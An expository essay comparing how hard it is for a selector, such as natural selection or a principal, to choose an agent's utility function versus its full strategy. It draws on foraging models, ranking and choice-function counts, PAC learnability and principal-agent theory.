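# Selecting utility functions or selecting full strategies: which is easier?

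## What is being selected, and what would make it easier?

Something outside an agent often shapes its behaviour. Natural selection shapes animals, a firm's owner instructs a manager, and a training procedure adjusts a machine. A selector is any process or person that fixes an agent's traits in this way, by keeping those that do well.

A selector can choose a full strategy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, or a utility function, which specifies what the agent wants and leaves the agent to choose its actions. Most research relevant to which is easier comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how traits spread when an agent's success depends on what others do. In its models, the selector is usually natural selection.

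### One forager, described twice

For example, an animal that looks for food each morning can go after fish or berries, at a lake or along a river, so it has four actions. Each food is either plentiful or scarce at each place, which makes sixteen possible situations, and the animal can see which one it is in.

A table with sixteen rows would completely describe the animal's behavior. Each row gives a situation and the action the animal takes in it. For example, when fish are scarce everywhere and berries are plentiful only by the river, the animal picks berries by the river. A strategy is a rule of this kind, with an action for every situation the agent could face.

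We can also describe the same animal in three parts: a utility function, beliefs and a choice rule. The utility function assigns 3 to a meal of fish, 2 to a meal of berries and 0 to no meal. The animal believes that a search succeeds nine times in ten where the food is plentiful and three times in ten where it is scarce. Its choice rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which here is the utility of the meal multiplied by the chance of getting it. Fish score 2.7 where they are plentiful and 0.9 where they are scarce, while berries score 1.8 and 0.6. So the animal fishes wherever fish are plentiful, turns to berries when only berries are plentiful, and fishes when everything is scarce. With a rule for ties between the two places, these parts reproduce all sixteen rows without listing any of them. An agent that works out its actions this way is an optimiser, and its beliefs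 about what would follow from each action make up its causal model.

If the utility of berries rises from 2 to 4, ten of the sixteen rows change at once. The animal now picks berries on every morning when both foods are plentiful somewhere or both are scarce everywhere.

The example simplifies one in Robson and Robalino (2025), *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Their forager divides her time among any number of foods and places, and her rate of having offspring depends on how much she gets of every food, so a balanced diet can raise it. That rate is her fitness, the measure by which the selector keeps or discards agents. Fitness is separate from utility, since the animal above wants fish while natural selection works through offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people have utility for anything other than descendants if descendants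 are what counts in evolution.

### Selecting strategies and selecting preferences

In many situations, the best action depends on what other agents do. Suppose two foragers have a catch worth 2 units and one of them proposes how to divide it. Huck and Oechssler (1998) studied a simple version of this exchange, the mini ultimatum game, in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*. The proposer offers either an even split or a small amount ε, keeping the rest. The responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing.

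A strategy for this game contains an offer to make as proposer and a reply to each offer as responder. The replies form a response function, the part of a strategy that specifies how to act given what another agent does or what kind of agent it is. A fixed-action strategy has no response function, because the agent plays the same action whatever the other player is like.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The mini ultimatum game has one in which the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder accepts any offer. It has another in which the responder would reject an unfair offer, so the proposer makes the fair one. The responder loses nothing by being ready to refuse, because no unfair offer comes. The gain in this definition is in utility when agents choose their strategies, and in fitness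 when the strategies themselves compete.

A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common in a population, a rare alternative cannot displace it. The trait can be a strategy or a preference, and evolutionary game theory has a family of models for each.

In the direct approach, each agent has a strategy, the agents play each other, and the strategies that earn more fitness spread. Huck and Oechssler assume that everyone accepts a fair offer. This leaves four possible strategies in their game, because an agent can offer fairly or unfairly and can accept every offer or only the even split.

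In the indirect approach, agents carry preferences that produce their behaviour. Huck and Oechssler describe two types. One cares only about its own share. The other also gets extra utility from rejecting an unfair offer, enough to outweigh the ε it gives up. These preferences determine how each type responds to an offer, but to decide what to offer, an agent of either type must also consider the make-up of the population. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a proposer must choose one offer for ten partners. An unfair offer brings 1.8 from every partner who accepts it. If five of the ten would accept, the average is 0.9, less than the 1 that a fair offer always brings, so the proposer offers fairly. If six would accept, the average is 1.08, and the same agent with the same preferences makes the unfair offer. The extra utility from rejecting an unfair offer affects the responder's choice but adds nothing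 to its fitness, which depends only on the units it consumes.

Güth and Yaari pioneered this approach in 1992, and Güth coined its name in 1995, according to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020). Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, trace related ideas to Becker in 1976. In their account, agents act on their existing preferences in the short run and earn fitness from their actions, and in the long run differences in fitness change which preferences are common. Huck and Oechssler point out that children also take their values from parents and peers, so inheritance need not be genetic.

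The early papers were meant to explain behaviour that looks irrational. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, asked why anyone would retaliate when it is too late to prevent the harm, and argued that agents with an incentive to reciprocate can reproduce more successfully than agents without one. Huck and Oechssler favoured the indirect approach because it fit how people behave in experiments. Neither reason implies that preferences are easier to select. The models mostly assume that selection acts on preferences, and are used to work out which preferences win. The outcome depends largely on whether agents can detect one another's preferences.

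The two approaches also overlap. In a footnote, Huck and Oechssler call the distinction one of degree, since a modeller using the direct approach could give every agent a fully contingent strategy, the equivalent of the forager's whole table. Similarly, the indirect approach can be used to fix a single action. Wang and Wu allow a type whose utility is 1 when it plays one particular action and 0 otherwise, so it always plays that action even though it is formally an optimiser. Either approach can therefore produce the same behaviour, but the selector has to set different things to get it.

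### Utility as a description and utility as a part

Even that difference disappears if a utility function is only a description of choices, as it commonly is in economics. An observer who watches the forager for long enough and finds its choices consistent can write down a utility function that it acts as if it were maximising, even if nothing inside the animal corresponds to it.

Robson and Robalino report three kinds of utility that Robson and Samuelson distinguished in 2024. Representational utility is a device used by the observer. Substantive utility exists inside the agent as measurable brain activity that drives choice. Hedonic utility is substantive utility that the agent also experiences as pleasure. Robson and Robalino think the evidence for this additional claim is less complete.

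Selection can act on a utility function only in the substantive sense. In the representational sense, a utility function is an observer's summary of behaviour. A mutation can change that summary only by changing the behaviour, so selecting the utility function is the same as selecting a strategy. But if something in the forager's brain stores the value of berries, a mutation can change that value without changing the beliefs or the choice rule. This is true whether or not the animal enjoys the berries.

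Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives an example of behaviour that looks like a preference but is not one in the substantive sense. Sea slugs eat almost anything and would eat their own eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that inhibits feeding. No state of the slug assigns a low value to eating the eggs, although an observer could describe the slug as preferring intact eggs to a meal.

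The case that some animals do have substantive utility rests partly on a 2014 experiment by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, which Robson and Robalino describe. The experimenters offered two monkeys gambles over amounts of juice, found the certain amount each monkey treated as equal to each gamble, and built a utility curve from those choices. The curve also predicted choices among gambles not used to build it. The experimenters then gave the monkeys unexpected amounts of juice and recorded from neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The firing rates followed much the same curve. Robson and Robalino take this as evidence that the brain represents utility directly and that this representation apparently drives choice. The match is striking, but a match in two animals cannot establish causation, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine serves learning or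 wanting. Spurrett cites recordings closer to the moment of decision, from brain circuits that produce eye movements. Activity there before a movement varied with the relative return on each option.

An animal can also have preferences for only some purposes. Spurrett imagines a creature that ranks its foods in detail but switches between foraging and other activities without consulting any ranking. Selection on such an animal would act on its preferences when it chooses food and on fixed responses when it switches activities.

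### Four senses of "tractable"

Calling one option easier could mean that the selector has less to specify, that it needs less information, that a search finds a good version more readily, or that the finished agent needs fewer resources to run. An option can be easier in one of these senses and harder in another, so we can conclude little about the others from evidence about one.

The forager's table has sixteen entries, while its utility function has two numbers, of which only the ratio matters. A utility function saves entries by using the same numbers in many situations, so in a single game it may save none. In the standard model in Galeazzi and Franke's *Smart Transformations* (2015), a preference assigns a number to every pair of actions the two players might take. With two actions each, the selector sets four numbers to obtain one action. Galeazzi and Franke also study preferences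 that cover a whole class of games, such as a preference for one's own payoff minus the other player's, where a single rule applies to every game in the class. The count should also include the agent's beliefs, unless the agent can learn them. Samuelson and Swinkels illustrate the scale by comparing a fairly complete account of basic grammar, which can fit in a couple of dozen pages, with a summary of what people now know about nutrition, which would run to thousands.

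The information a selector needs is separate from the length of what it writes. To fill in a row of the table correctly, it needs some way of telling which action does best in that situation. An owner who instructs a manager may know this. Natural selection instead works through the success or failure of earlier generations, which can only reflect situations those generations met. Setting the forager's utilities takes information about what fish and berries do for survival and reproduction, but not about where the fish are this morning.

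Search can be hard even when the target is small. Natural selection works largely through slight variations on what already exists, so it matters whether each small step towards a good design brings some improvement. Samuelson and Swinkels model an animal that must accept or reject a risky chance to eat. It gets utility 1 from surviving to reproduce and utility *y* from the act of eating, and it accepts whenever

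*y* + δ > 0,

where δ is its own estimate of how much eating would change its chance of success. As *y* varies, the true chance of success has a single peak under the conditions they impose, so a run of small mutations, each slightly better than the last, leads to the best value. Giving the animal an inborn understanding of how vitamin A affects its body would also be a matter of trial and error, but in what they call "a massively higher dimensional space". Their comparison sets tastes against knowledge, however, and leaves open whether tastes are easier to find than a table of responses. They call the problem trivial where the odds never change, because selection then need only reward the right action. Their model also leaves out other agents, whose behaviour could move the peak while the search is under way.

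Running costs fall on the agent once it exists. An optimiser has to estimate and compare consequences each time it acts, and the organ that does this can be a burden. Samuelson and Swinkels point to the energy the human brain uses, the danger that infants' large heads pose to mothers in childbirth, and the long development after birth. Spurrett accepts that producing and processing values might take more resources than an arrangement like the sea slug's. But he replies that fixed priorities also have a disadvantage, because an animal that puts any amount of one good above any amount of another can never give up a little of the first for a lot of the second. A detailed table avoids that rigidity, but the forager then has to store all sixteen rows, including those for mornings that rarely occur. Both kinds of agent therefore bear a complexity cost, which is the fitness lost to storing, learning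 or running a decision rule.

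## How many strategies are there for each set of preferences?

A forager with four actions and sixteen possible mornings can have any of 4¹⁶ strategies, about 4.3 billion, because it can take any of the four actions on each morning. A selector that sets only the utilities of fish and berries, and leaves the animal's beliefs and its rule for ties alone, can produce only four of these strategies. If a meal of berries is worth less than a third of a meal of fish, the animal always fishes. If berries are worth more than that but less than fish, it picks berries only on mornings when berries alone are plentiful. If they are worth more than fish but less than three times as much, it fishes only when fish alone are plentiful. If they are worth more than three times as much, it always picks berries. There are therefore about a billion times as many strategies as sets of preferences that lead to different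 behaviour.

This is the simplest reason to think preferences are easier to select. The reduction helps only if one of the four tables is good, and its size depends heavily on the example.

### Rankings and menus

Suppose an agent chooses among *N* alternatives, but only some of them, called the menu, are available on any occasion. A choice function selects one alternative from every menu, so it is a full strategy for an agent whose situations differ only in their menus. An agent with preferences ranks the *N* alternatives without ties and picks the highest-ranked one on the menu.

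With four alternatives there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings. There are also six menus of two alternatives, four menus of three and one menu of four, so the number of choice functions is

2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 64 × 81 × 4 = 20,736.

With four options, only one choice function in 864 follows a ranking. A choice function follows a ranking exactly when removing unpicked options from a menu never changes the pick (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002, *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*). Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

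Larger numbers are easier to compare in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among *M* possibilities takes log₂ *M* bits. Ten alternatives have 3,628,800 rankings, so a selector needs about 22 bits to specify one. To specify a choice function, it needs log₂ *k* bits for every menu of *k* alternatives:

| Alternatives on the menu | Number of menus | Bits per menu | Bits in all |
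|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 1.00 | 45 |
| 3 | 120 | 1.58 | 190 |
| 4 | 210 | 2.00 | 420 |
| 5 | 252 | 2.32 | 585 |
| 6 | 210 | 2.58 | 543 |
| 7 | 120 | 2.81 | 337 |
| 8 | 45 | 3.00 | 135 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.17 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.32 | 3 |
| Total | 1,013 | | 2,290 |

A choice function therefore takes about a hundred times as many bits as a ranking. Most of this gap comes from the variety of menus. If every menu contains just two of the ten alternatives, there are 45 menus, and a choice function takes 45 bits, while the ranking still takes 22.

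### Counts in games

In a game with few situations, the comparison can be reversed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who sees the other's action before moving has four possible response functions: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other's action, or do the opposite.

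The game has four outcomes, and a selector could give the player any of the 24 rankings of them. The player's response depends only on which outcome it prefers when the other player cooperates and which it prefers when the other player defects. There are therefore only four response functions, each produced by six rankings, so selecting a ranking requires specifying more than selecting a response function does.

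Now suppose the player sees the other's response function before moving, and the other then responds to the player's action. With four response functions and two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Rankings of the four outcomes can produce fourteen of them. One of the two exceptions is to cooperate with players whose action is fixed and defect against the copier and the player who does the opposite. A ranking that produced this rule would have to place mutual cooperation above exploiting a cooperator, that above being exploited, that above mutual defection, and mutual defection above mutual cooperation, which is circular. The other exception is the same rule with cooperation and defection swapped.

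Repetition makes strategies much larger. Each round of a prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so in a game of five rounds the number of histories after which a player must act is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341.

With two actions at each history, there are 2³⁴¹ full strategies, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁰². Many of these differ only after histories that the player's own earlier moves rule out. The first player's observable behavior depends only on the other player's sequence of moves. The first player must act after 31 such sequences, which leaves 2³¹ distinct ways of behaving, or about 2.1 billion.

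Preferences in this game take less information to specify if they cover single rounds rather than whole games. A player that adds up its utilities over the rounds needs four numbers, one for each outcome of a round, however many rounds there are. But five rounds can unfold in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, and ranking them all takes about 8,770 bits, compared with 341 for a full strategy.

### How many examples identify a ranking?

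The number of possibilities also affects how much evidence it takes to choose among them. *Learnability and rationality of choice* (Kalai, 2003) studies this problem using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a concept from statistical learning theory. An observer who knows that an agent follows some ranking, but not which one, sees the agent's picks from randomly drawn menus and then has to predict its picks from others. The same mathematics applies when a principal or a training procedure uses the right picks for some menus to select an agent that should get the rest right too. It fits natural selection less well, because there is no list of right picks to work from.

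The definition allows for two kinds of failure. The sample might be unrepresentative, for instance if the same menu keeps coming up, so the observer accepts a small probability δ of being misled. A small sample also cannot separate two choice functions that differ on only a few menus, so the observer accepts an error rate ε. A class of choice functions is PAC-learnable from *t* examples if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the class that fits all *t* examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future menus. This must hold whichever member the agent follows and whatever distribution the menus come from, as long as the examples and the future menus share that distribution.

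A calculation with ten alternatives, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 shows why rankings do well. A ranking that is wrong on more than a tenth of menus has a chance below 0.9ᵗ of fitting *t* random examples. There are 3,628,800 rankings, so the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is below 3,628,800 × 0.9ᵗ. This bound falls below 0.05 once *t* reaches 172, so that many examples are enough.

If the agent could follow any choice function, its picks from the menus already seen would not limit its picks from the others. With all 1,013 menus equally likely, the observer would have to see at least 912 of them to guarantee the same accuracy.

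The calculation gives a number of examples that grows with log *N*!, which is somewhat faster than *N*. Kalai proved that growth in proportion to *N* is enough. For choices between pairs, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class explains why. This dimension is the size of the largest set of problems on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Salant (2007) explains in *On the learnability of majority rule* that, for fixed ε and δ, the number of examples needed lies between two linear functions of the VC dimension.

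Rankings of *N* alternatives have a VC dimension of *N* − 1. Any choices from the *N* − 1 pairs of consecutive alternatives (the first and second, the second and third, and so on) fit some ranking. But any set of *N* pairs contains a closed loop, and no ranking fits choices that go around it, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. If choices are unrestricted, every pattern is possible, so the dimension is the full number of pairs, *N*(*N* − 1)/2. With 100 alternatives, the dimension is 99 for rankings and 4,950 for unrestricted choices.

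Kalai's result covers menus of every size, so an answer can be any of several alternatives and the VC dimension does not directly apply. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) describes the measure Kalai used instead. Each menu in a set is matched with one of its alternatives. The set qualifies if, for every subset of its menus, some function in the class picks the matched alternatives on that subset and on no other menus in the set. The measure is the size of the largest set that qualifies.

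Kalai also proved that rankings are optimal, in terms of PAC-learnability, among classes that are invariant under permutations of the alternatives. In an invariant class, swapping the labels on the alternatives turns any member into another member, so the class treats all the alternatives alike. The theorem needs some condition like this, because a class whose only member is "pick whatever comes first in the alphabet" can be learned without any examples. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a selector that has prior information about which alternatives are good, and such a selector may do better with a narrower class of strategies.

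The VC dimension of other classes also grows linearly in *N*. Salant studied committees of three, in which each member has a ranking and the majority decides between pairs of alternatives. An individual who compares options on three criteria and goes with the majority behaves in the same way. The majority can prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, in which case no single ranking fits its choices. The VC dimension of this class is still between 3(*N* − 2) and 99*N*.

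The two classes differ much more when choices must be learned exactly. A teacher can convey a ranking of ten alternatives with nine examples, by comparing each alternative with the next one down. To convey the choices of a three-member committee, the teacher may need all 45 pairs, because a committee can agree with a ranking on 44 pairs and reverse the remaining one. If the teacher can show each member's choices separately, 27 examples are enough, nine per member. Exactly specifying an agent with a few simple criteria is therefore much easier when the selector can set those criteria directly.

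A committee with enough members can produce any pattern of pairwise choices, so the advantage disappears. In *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, a discussion paper that preceded the article, Kalai (2001) conjectured that choices that genuinely aggregate those of a large society can never be learned from a number of examples polynomial in *N*. Salant also cautions that even when a small sample determines most of a committee's choices, there may be no fast way to find a committee that fits the sample.

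### When one ranking is not enough

A selector might want behaviour that no single ranking produces. Kalai and colleagues counted the rankings needed to account for a choice function, as a measure of how far it is from following a single ranking. A set of rankings accounts for a choice function if every pick is the best available alternative according to at least one ranking in the set.

Luce and Raiffa describe a diner who orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings of the dishes account for this. The diner may take frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, and use one ranking for good kitchens and another for the rest.

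No choice function needs more than *N* − 1 rankings. The construction starts with an alternative *b* that the agent does not pick from the full menu. Each other alternative gets a ranking with that alternative first and *b* second. Any pick other than *b* is at the top of its own ranking. If the agent picks *b*, the menu is not the full one, so some alternative *x* is missing, and *b* is the best available alternative in the ranking that starts with *x*.

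Kalai and colleagues proved that as *N* grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than *N* − 1 rankings can account for tends to zero. A selector would have to specify more than the rankings, because it must also specify which ranking applies to which menu. For ten alternatives, nine rankings take about 196 bits, while an arbitrary choice function takes 2,290. The other 2,100 or so bits match rankings to menus. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude, and that two rankings explain the diner well partly because it is simple to describe when each one applies.

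Most choice functions are patternless, however, and a selector is unlikely to want one. Some orderly rules also need many rankings. An agent that always takes the second-best item on the menu, such as the second-largest slice of cake, needs log₂ *N* rankings for *N* alternatives, rounded up, so it needs four for ten alternatives. An agent that always picks the median political candidate on a left-to-right scale needs almost as many rankings as an arbitrary choice function. With 10,000 candidates, it needs between 9,400 and 9,901.

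Both rules take one line to state. Each ordering of the alternatives gives one rule of each kind, so there are exactly as many second-best rules as rankings. The calculation for ten alternatives depended only on the size of the class, so the same 172 examples are enough to learn a second-best rule. The class is small because each rule is built from an ordering, whether the agent takes the best available alternative or the second best.

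### Long utility functions and short strategies

Any strategy maximises some utility function. If a function assigns utility 1 to the action the strategy prescribes in each situation and 0 to every other action, an optimiser with that function will follow the strategy exactly. For a full strategy in the five-round prisoner's dilemma, writing this function down takes 341 entries, as many as the strategy itself, so selecting the function is no easier than selecting the strategy.

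The same can be done with menus by redescribing the alternatives. Kalai and colleagues report Sen's example of a guest at a tea party who takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy. A single ranking fits the guest's behaviour if taking a slice when it is the largest on offer counts as a different outcome from taking the same slice when a larger one is available. Ten slices then give twenty outcomes, and a ranking of them takes 61 bits to specify, still far below 2,290. In the extreme case, each pick from each menu counts as a separate outcome. Ten alternatives then give 5,110 outcomes, and every choice function fits some ranking of them. But each outcome occurs on only one menu, so its place in the ranking doesn't help predict what the agent will choose from any other menu.

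Strategies can also be much shorter than their tables. Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's last action. Three entries specify it for a game of any length: an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. There are only eight strategies of this form, so a selector limited to these would have a smaller space to search than one choosing among the 24 rankings of the outcomes of one round.

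Strategies with descriptions this short are very rare. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions of under 100 bits, so fewer than one in 2²⁴¹ of the full strategies for five rounds can have one. The same limit applies to strategies that come from a short utility function, once the agent's beliefs and way of choosing are fixed. The question for a selector is then which kind of short description covers the strategies that do well, and counting possibilities can't answer it.

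A short utility function covers many situations only when the same outcomes keep coming up. Ten alternatives make 45 pairs, and a ranking links the choices from all of them. But if an agent only ever faced five of those pairs, with no alternative in more than one, all 32 combinations of choices would fit some ranking, so an observer couldn't infer the fifth choice from the other four. Basu and Echenique give an extreme case, in which every real number is an alternative. An observer can always find another pair that shares no member with the earlier ones, so the VC dimension of rankings is infinite and no number of examples is enough to learn them.

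The agent's beliefs can also add to the total. Basu and Echenique study choices between uncertain prospects, which pay amounts that depend on the state of the world. They hold the utility of money fixed and let the beliefs vary. If the agent has ordinary probabilities, the VC dimension equals the number of states, so it is ten for ten states. In Choquet expected utility, the agent gives a weight to every set of states, and the weights need not add up as probabilities do. The dimension is then at least 252 for ten states and at least 184,756 for twenty. In max–min expected utility, the agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each prospect by the worst of them. The dimension is then infinite if there are three or more states. An optimiser with beliefs this flexible could take more evidence to identify than a table of responses, even if its utility function were very simple.

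Preferences therefore take less information to specify than strategies only when they cover a modest set of outcomes that recur across many situations, and when the beliefs that go with them are also compact or come from the agent's own learning. The forager's preferences meet the first condition, because the same two kinds of meal are at stake on all sixteen mornings. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player who moves second faces only two situations, and no outcome can occur in both, so the player's ranking of outcomes takes more information to specify than the player's responses.

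## What does the selector gain by leaving the action to the agent?

The main argument for selecting preferences is that they let the agent act on information the selector lacks. Even with room for a full table of responses, a selector may be unable to determine which responses belong in it. Natural selection can set the response to a situation only if that situation recurred often enough for the better response to spread. A forager that can see where the fish are this morning has information that none of its ancestors had.

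### The owner and the manager

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal depends on the actions of an agent who knows things the principal doesn't. In the usual example, the owner of a firm hires a manager, who knows the daily business and his own effort. The owner sees only the profits, which are an unreliable sign of effort, and writes a contract that gives the manager a reason to raise profits.

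Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, traces the comparison between natural selection and a principal to a 1994 book by Binmore. Binmore described the individual as nature's "eyes", and Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, apply the same image to a hunter who observes the position and strength of his prey. They use the principal as a metaphor for the long-run result of trial and error, in which individuals whose inherited utility functions best promote their own fitness come to dominate the population.

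The selector should not leave everything to the agent, because it has useful information that the agent lacks. A single life is too short to reveal some facts that affected the survival of many generations. Robson and Robalino give the example of a balanced diet, whose benefits an individual might never notice from its own experience. An inherited utility function can make the individual want such a diet anyway.

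Rayo and Robson point out that the comparison with a firm is loose in several ways. An owner has to take the manager's wants as given and offer him pay, whereas the selector sets the agent's wants. The selector could also prescribe any action directly, which an owner who can't observe effort could not do. An owner with useful information could tell the manager, but natural selection has no way to pass information to the agent, even though the agent would gain from it.

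Preferences can carry information that the agent never learns. Suppose, for example, that an animal at a lake can fish or stay away. Fishing brings 1 unit of fitness if there is no crocodile and 0 if there is one, while staying away always brings 0.7. From its own experience, the animal estimates the chance of a crocodile at 20% when it sees ripples on the water and 5% when it doesn't. But crocodiles have been common in this region for thousands of generations, and the true chances are 60% and 10%.

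If the animal's utility were the same as its fitness, it would fish in both cases, because it would expect 0.8 even with ripples. In fact, fishing when there are ripples brings only 0.4 on average. Selection can correct this mistake without changing the animal's beliefs. Let the utility of staying away remain 0.7, but let fishing beside a crocodile have a utility of −2.27 and fishing in safety a utility of 1.07. With ripples, the expected utility of fishing is now

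0.2 × (−2.27) + 0.8 × 1.07 ≈ 0.4,

and without ripples it is about 0.9. Both figures match the true average fitness, so the animal stays away when it should. It still underestimates the danger, but it dislikes crocodiles enough to make up for that.

Rayo and Robson show when this kind of correction is possible with a finite number of states and signals. It always works if there are no more signals than states and the agent's beliefs after the different signals are linearly independent. For the animal at the lake, this only requires that ripples change its beliefs.

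### Foraging when the chances change

Robson and Robalino use their foraging model to show when the selector should hand over the choice of action. When the forager searches for food *i* at place *j*, she succeeds with probability *p*(*i*, *j*). Searches are so frequent that luck averages out, and each food arrives at a steady rate. If she spends a share π*ᵢ* of her time on food *i* and looks for it at place *jᵢ*, the food arrives at the rate π*ᵢ* *p*(*i*, *jᵢ*). Her fitness is then

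λ(π₁ *p*(1, *j*₁), π₂ *p*(2, *j*₂), …),

where the function λ increases with the supply of every food.

However the forager divides her time, she should look for each food where the chance of finding it is highest. She should then divide her time so as to maximise λ. If the chances have been the same for long enough, selection can fix both the places and the shares of time, leaving her nothing to decide. If the chances change too quickly for selection to follow, but she can observe them, she can reach the same optimum by maximising λ as her utility function.

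For example, suppose there are two foods, and λ is the square root of the rate of fish plus the square root of the rate of berries. Each extra unit of a food then adds less than the one before, so a mixed diet does best. The chances of success follow one of two patterns:

| | Fish, lake | Fish, river | Berries, lake | Berries, river | Best use of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Two thirds fishing at the lake, one third picking berries at the river |
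| Pattern B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | One third fishing at the river, two thirds picking berries at the lake |

The best use of time gives a fitness of 0.95 under either pattern. A forager with a built-in routine that is best for pattern A gets 0.95 while that pattern lasts, but only 0.52 under pattern B. A forager with λ as her utility function gets 0.95 under both.

This comparison is between preferences and a single fixed routine, but a full strategy can also respond to the chances. If A and B were the only patterns and both kept recurring, selection could build in an action for each, and the forager would do just as well without a utility function. Robson and Robalino rule out such an automaton because they assume local conditions are too new for selection to have prepared a response. This is plausible because there are so many possible patterns. If each chance can take nine values, two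 foods and two places give 9⁴ = 6,561 patterns, and ten foods and ten places give 9¹⁰⁰.

A strategy that is a general rule can also cover patterns that no ancestor met. In the example, the best shares of time are always proportional to the chances at the best places. So a forager who looked for each food at its best place and divided her time in this proportion would get the optimum under every pattern, without consulting a utility function. This rule is about as short as the description of λ. The foraging model therefore shows that the action should depend on what the agent sees, but not whether it should do so through preferences.

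Preferences work better than this rule when the structure of the problem changes. Suppose a flood makes the trip between the lake and the river so long that anyone who visits both loses a third of her time. Under pattern A, a forager who follows the proportional rule still visits both and gets 0.77. She would get 0.84 by staying at the lake and dividing her time there between fish and berries. An optimiser who accounts for the lost time finds this plan with the same utility function as before, whereas the rule would have to change.

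Rayo and Robson consider a utility function that encodes the full table by rewarding only the prescribed action. They think such an automaton is an unrealistic picture of humans, who constantly draw inferences and change their choices in response. They suggest that an intelligent animal that works out how to adapt to its surroundings is probably more efficient than one with an enormous list of built-in responses, but they call this argument speculative. They also accept that human utility includes some conditional responses, since a cold drink is more pleasant to someone who is hot.

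### Learning without beliefs about probabilities

The forager in this model can see the chances of success. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, asks what happens if the agent has to discover which option is better by trying both. He uses a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms without knowing either one's distribution in advance. Each arm gives a random reward drawn from its own distribution.

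In Robson's version, each try yields a rate of consumption, which determines the rate at which the agent produces offspring. The agent has a large but finite number of tries. To maximise its expected offspring, it must try both arms enough times to find the better one, without wasting too many tries on the worse one.

The agent can do this with a simple rule, which Vromen described in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003). The agent first alternates between the arms and tracks how much more utility one has brought in total than the other. Once this difference passes a critical value, the agent chooses the leading arm every time. It never estimates a probability or has to randomise.

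For example, suppose one arm brings a meal on 60% of tries and the other on 40%, and a meal has a utility of 1. Each time the agent tries both arms once, the better arm gains a point on the other with probability 0.36 and loses one with probability 0.16. If the agent waits for a lead of five points, it settles on the worse arm about 1.7% of the time. With a lead of ten points, this falls to about 0.03%, and the first stage takes about 100 tries on average. If the agent has 10,000 tries, it uses about fifty of them on the worse arm and so misses about ten of the 6,000 meals it could expect from always using the better one. With more tries, the critical value can be higher, which makes mistakes rarer, and the first stage can still take up a smaller share of the agent's life.

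The rule works only if the agent adds up the right quantity. Suppose one arm always pays 4 units of food and the other pays 0 or 9 with equal probability, and offspring arrive at a rate equal to the square root of consumption. The second arm pays more food on average, 4.5 units against 4. But the first produces offspring at a rate of 2, and the second at an average rate of only 1.5. An agent that keeps a total of food will settle on the wrong arm. One that keeps a total of square roots will settle on the right one. The selector therefore has to supply the function that converts consumption into offspring, and the agent can find out everything else. (An agent that counted its actual offspring would have too few of them to learn from.)

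One direction of Robson's result is that a utility function based on the rate of producing expected offspring, together with the simple rule, is enough for the agent to adapt to any unknown distributions.

Conversely, Robson proves that any rule that adapts optimally to all distributions must implicitly contain this same utility function. If the first arm in the example instead paid a constant amount, an agent that always adapts would have to settle on that arm when it paid more than 2.25 units, because the square root of 2.25 is 1.5, and on the risky arm when it paid less. By varying the amounts, an observer could trace the whole square-root curve, up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

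The converse therefore establishes how the agent chooses, but not what goes on inside it. In the terms that Robson and Samuelson introduced later, it establishes representational utility and leaves open whether the agent has substantive utility. A table listing an action for every possible history of payments could produce the same behaviour, though even with payments of only 0 or 1, twenty tries would require 1,048,575 rows (2²⁰ − 1). Vromen, crediting Binmore, similarly objects that genes could fully determine behaviour that meets every condition of revealed preference theory, which infers preferences from choices. Evidence that brains represent utility has to come from elsewhere, such as the recordings of monkeys' neurons.

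If a selector sets a strategy directly and wants it to adapt to every distribution, the strategy must treat each amount of food as the utility function would. The selector therefore still has to get these values right.

### What has to stay familiar

The information argument applies when familiar outcomes occur in new combinations. In the foraging model, the chances of finding fish and berries can change every morning, but what a fish does for reproduction has to stay the same for many generations. Suppose a parasite makes fish worthless, so that a forager's fitness is just the square root of her berry supply. Under pattern A, a forager with the old utility function still spends two thirds of her time fishing. Her fitness is 0.32, but it would be 0.55 if she picked berries all day. Knowing where to find fish doesn't help her, because her utility function still values fish that no longer contribute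 to reproduction.

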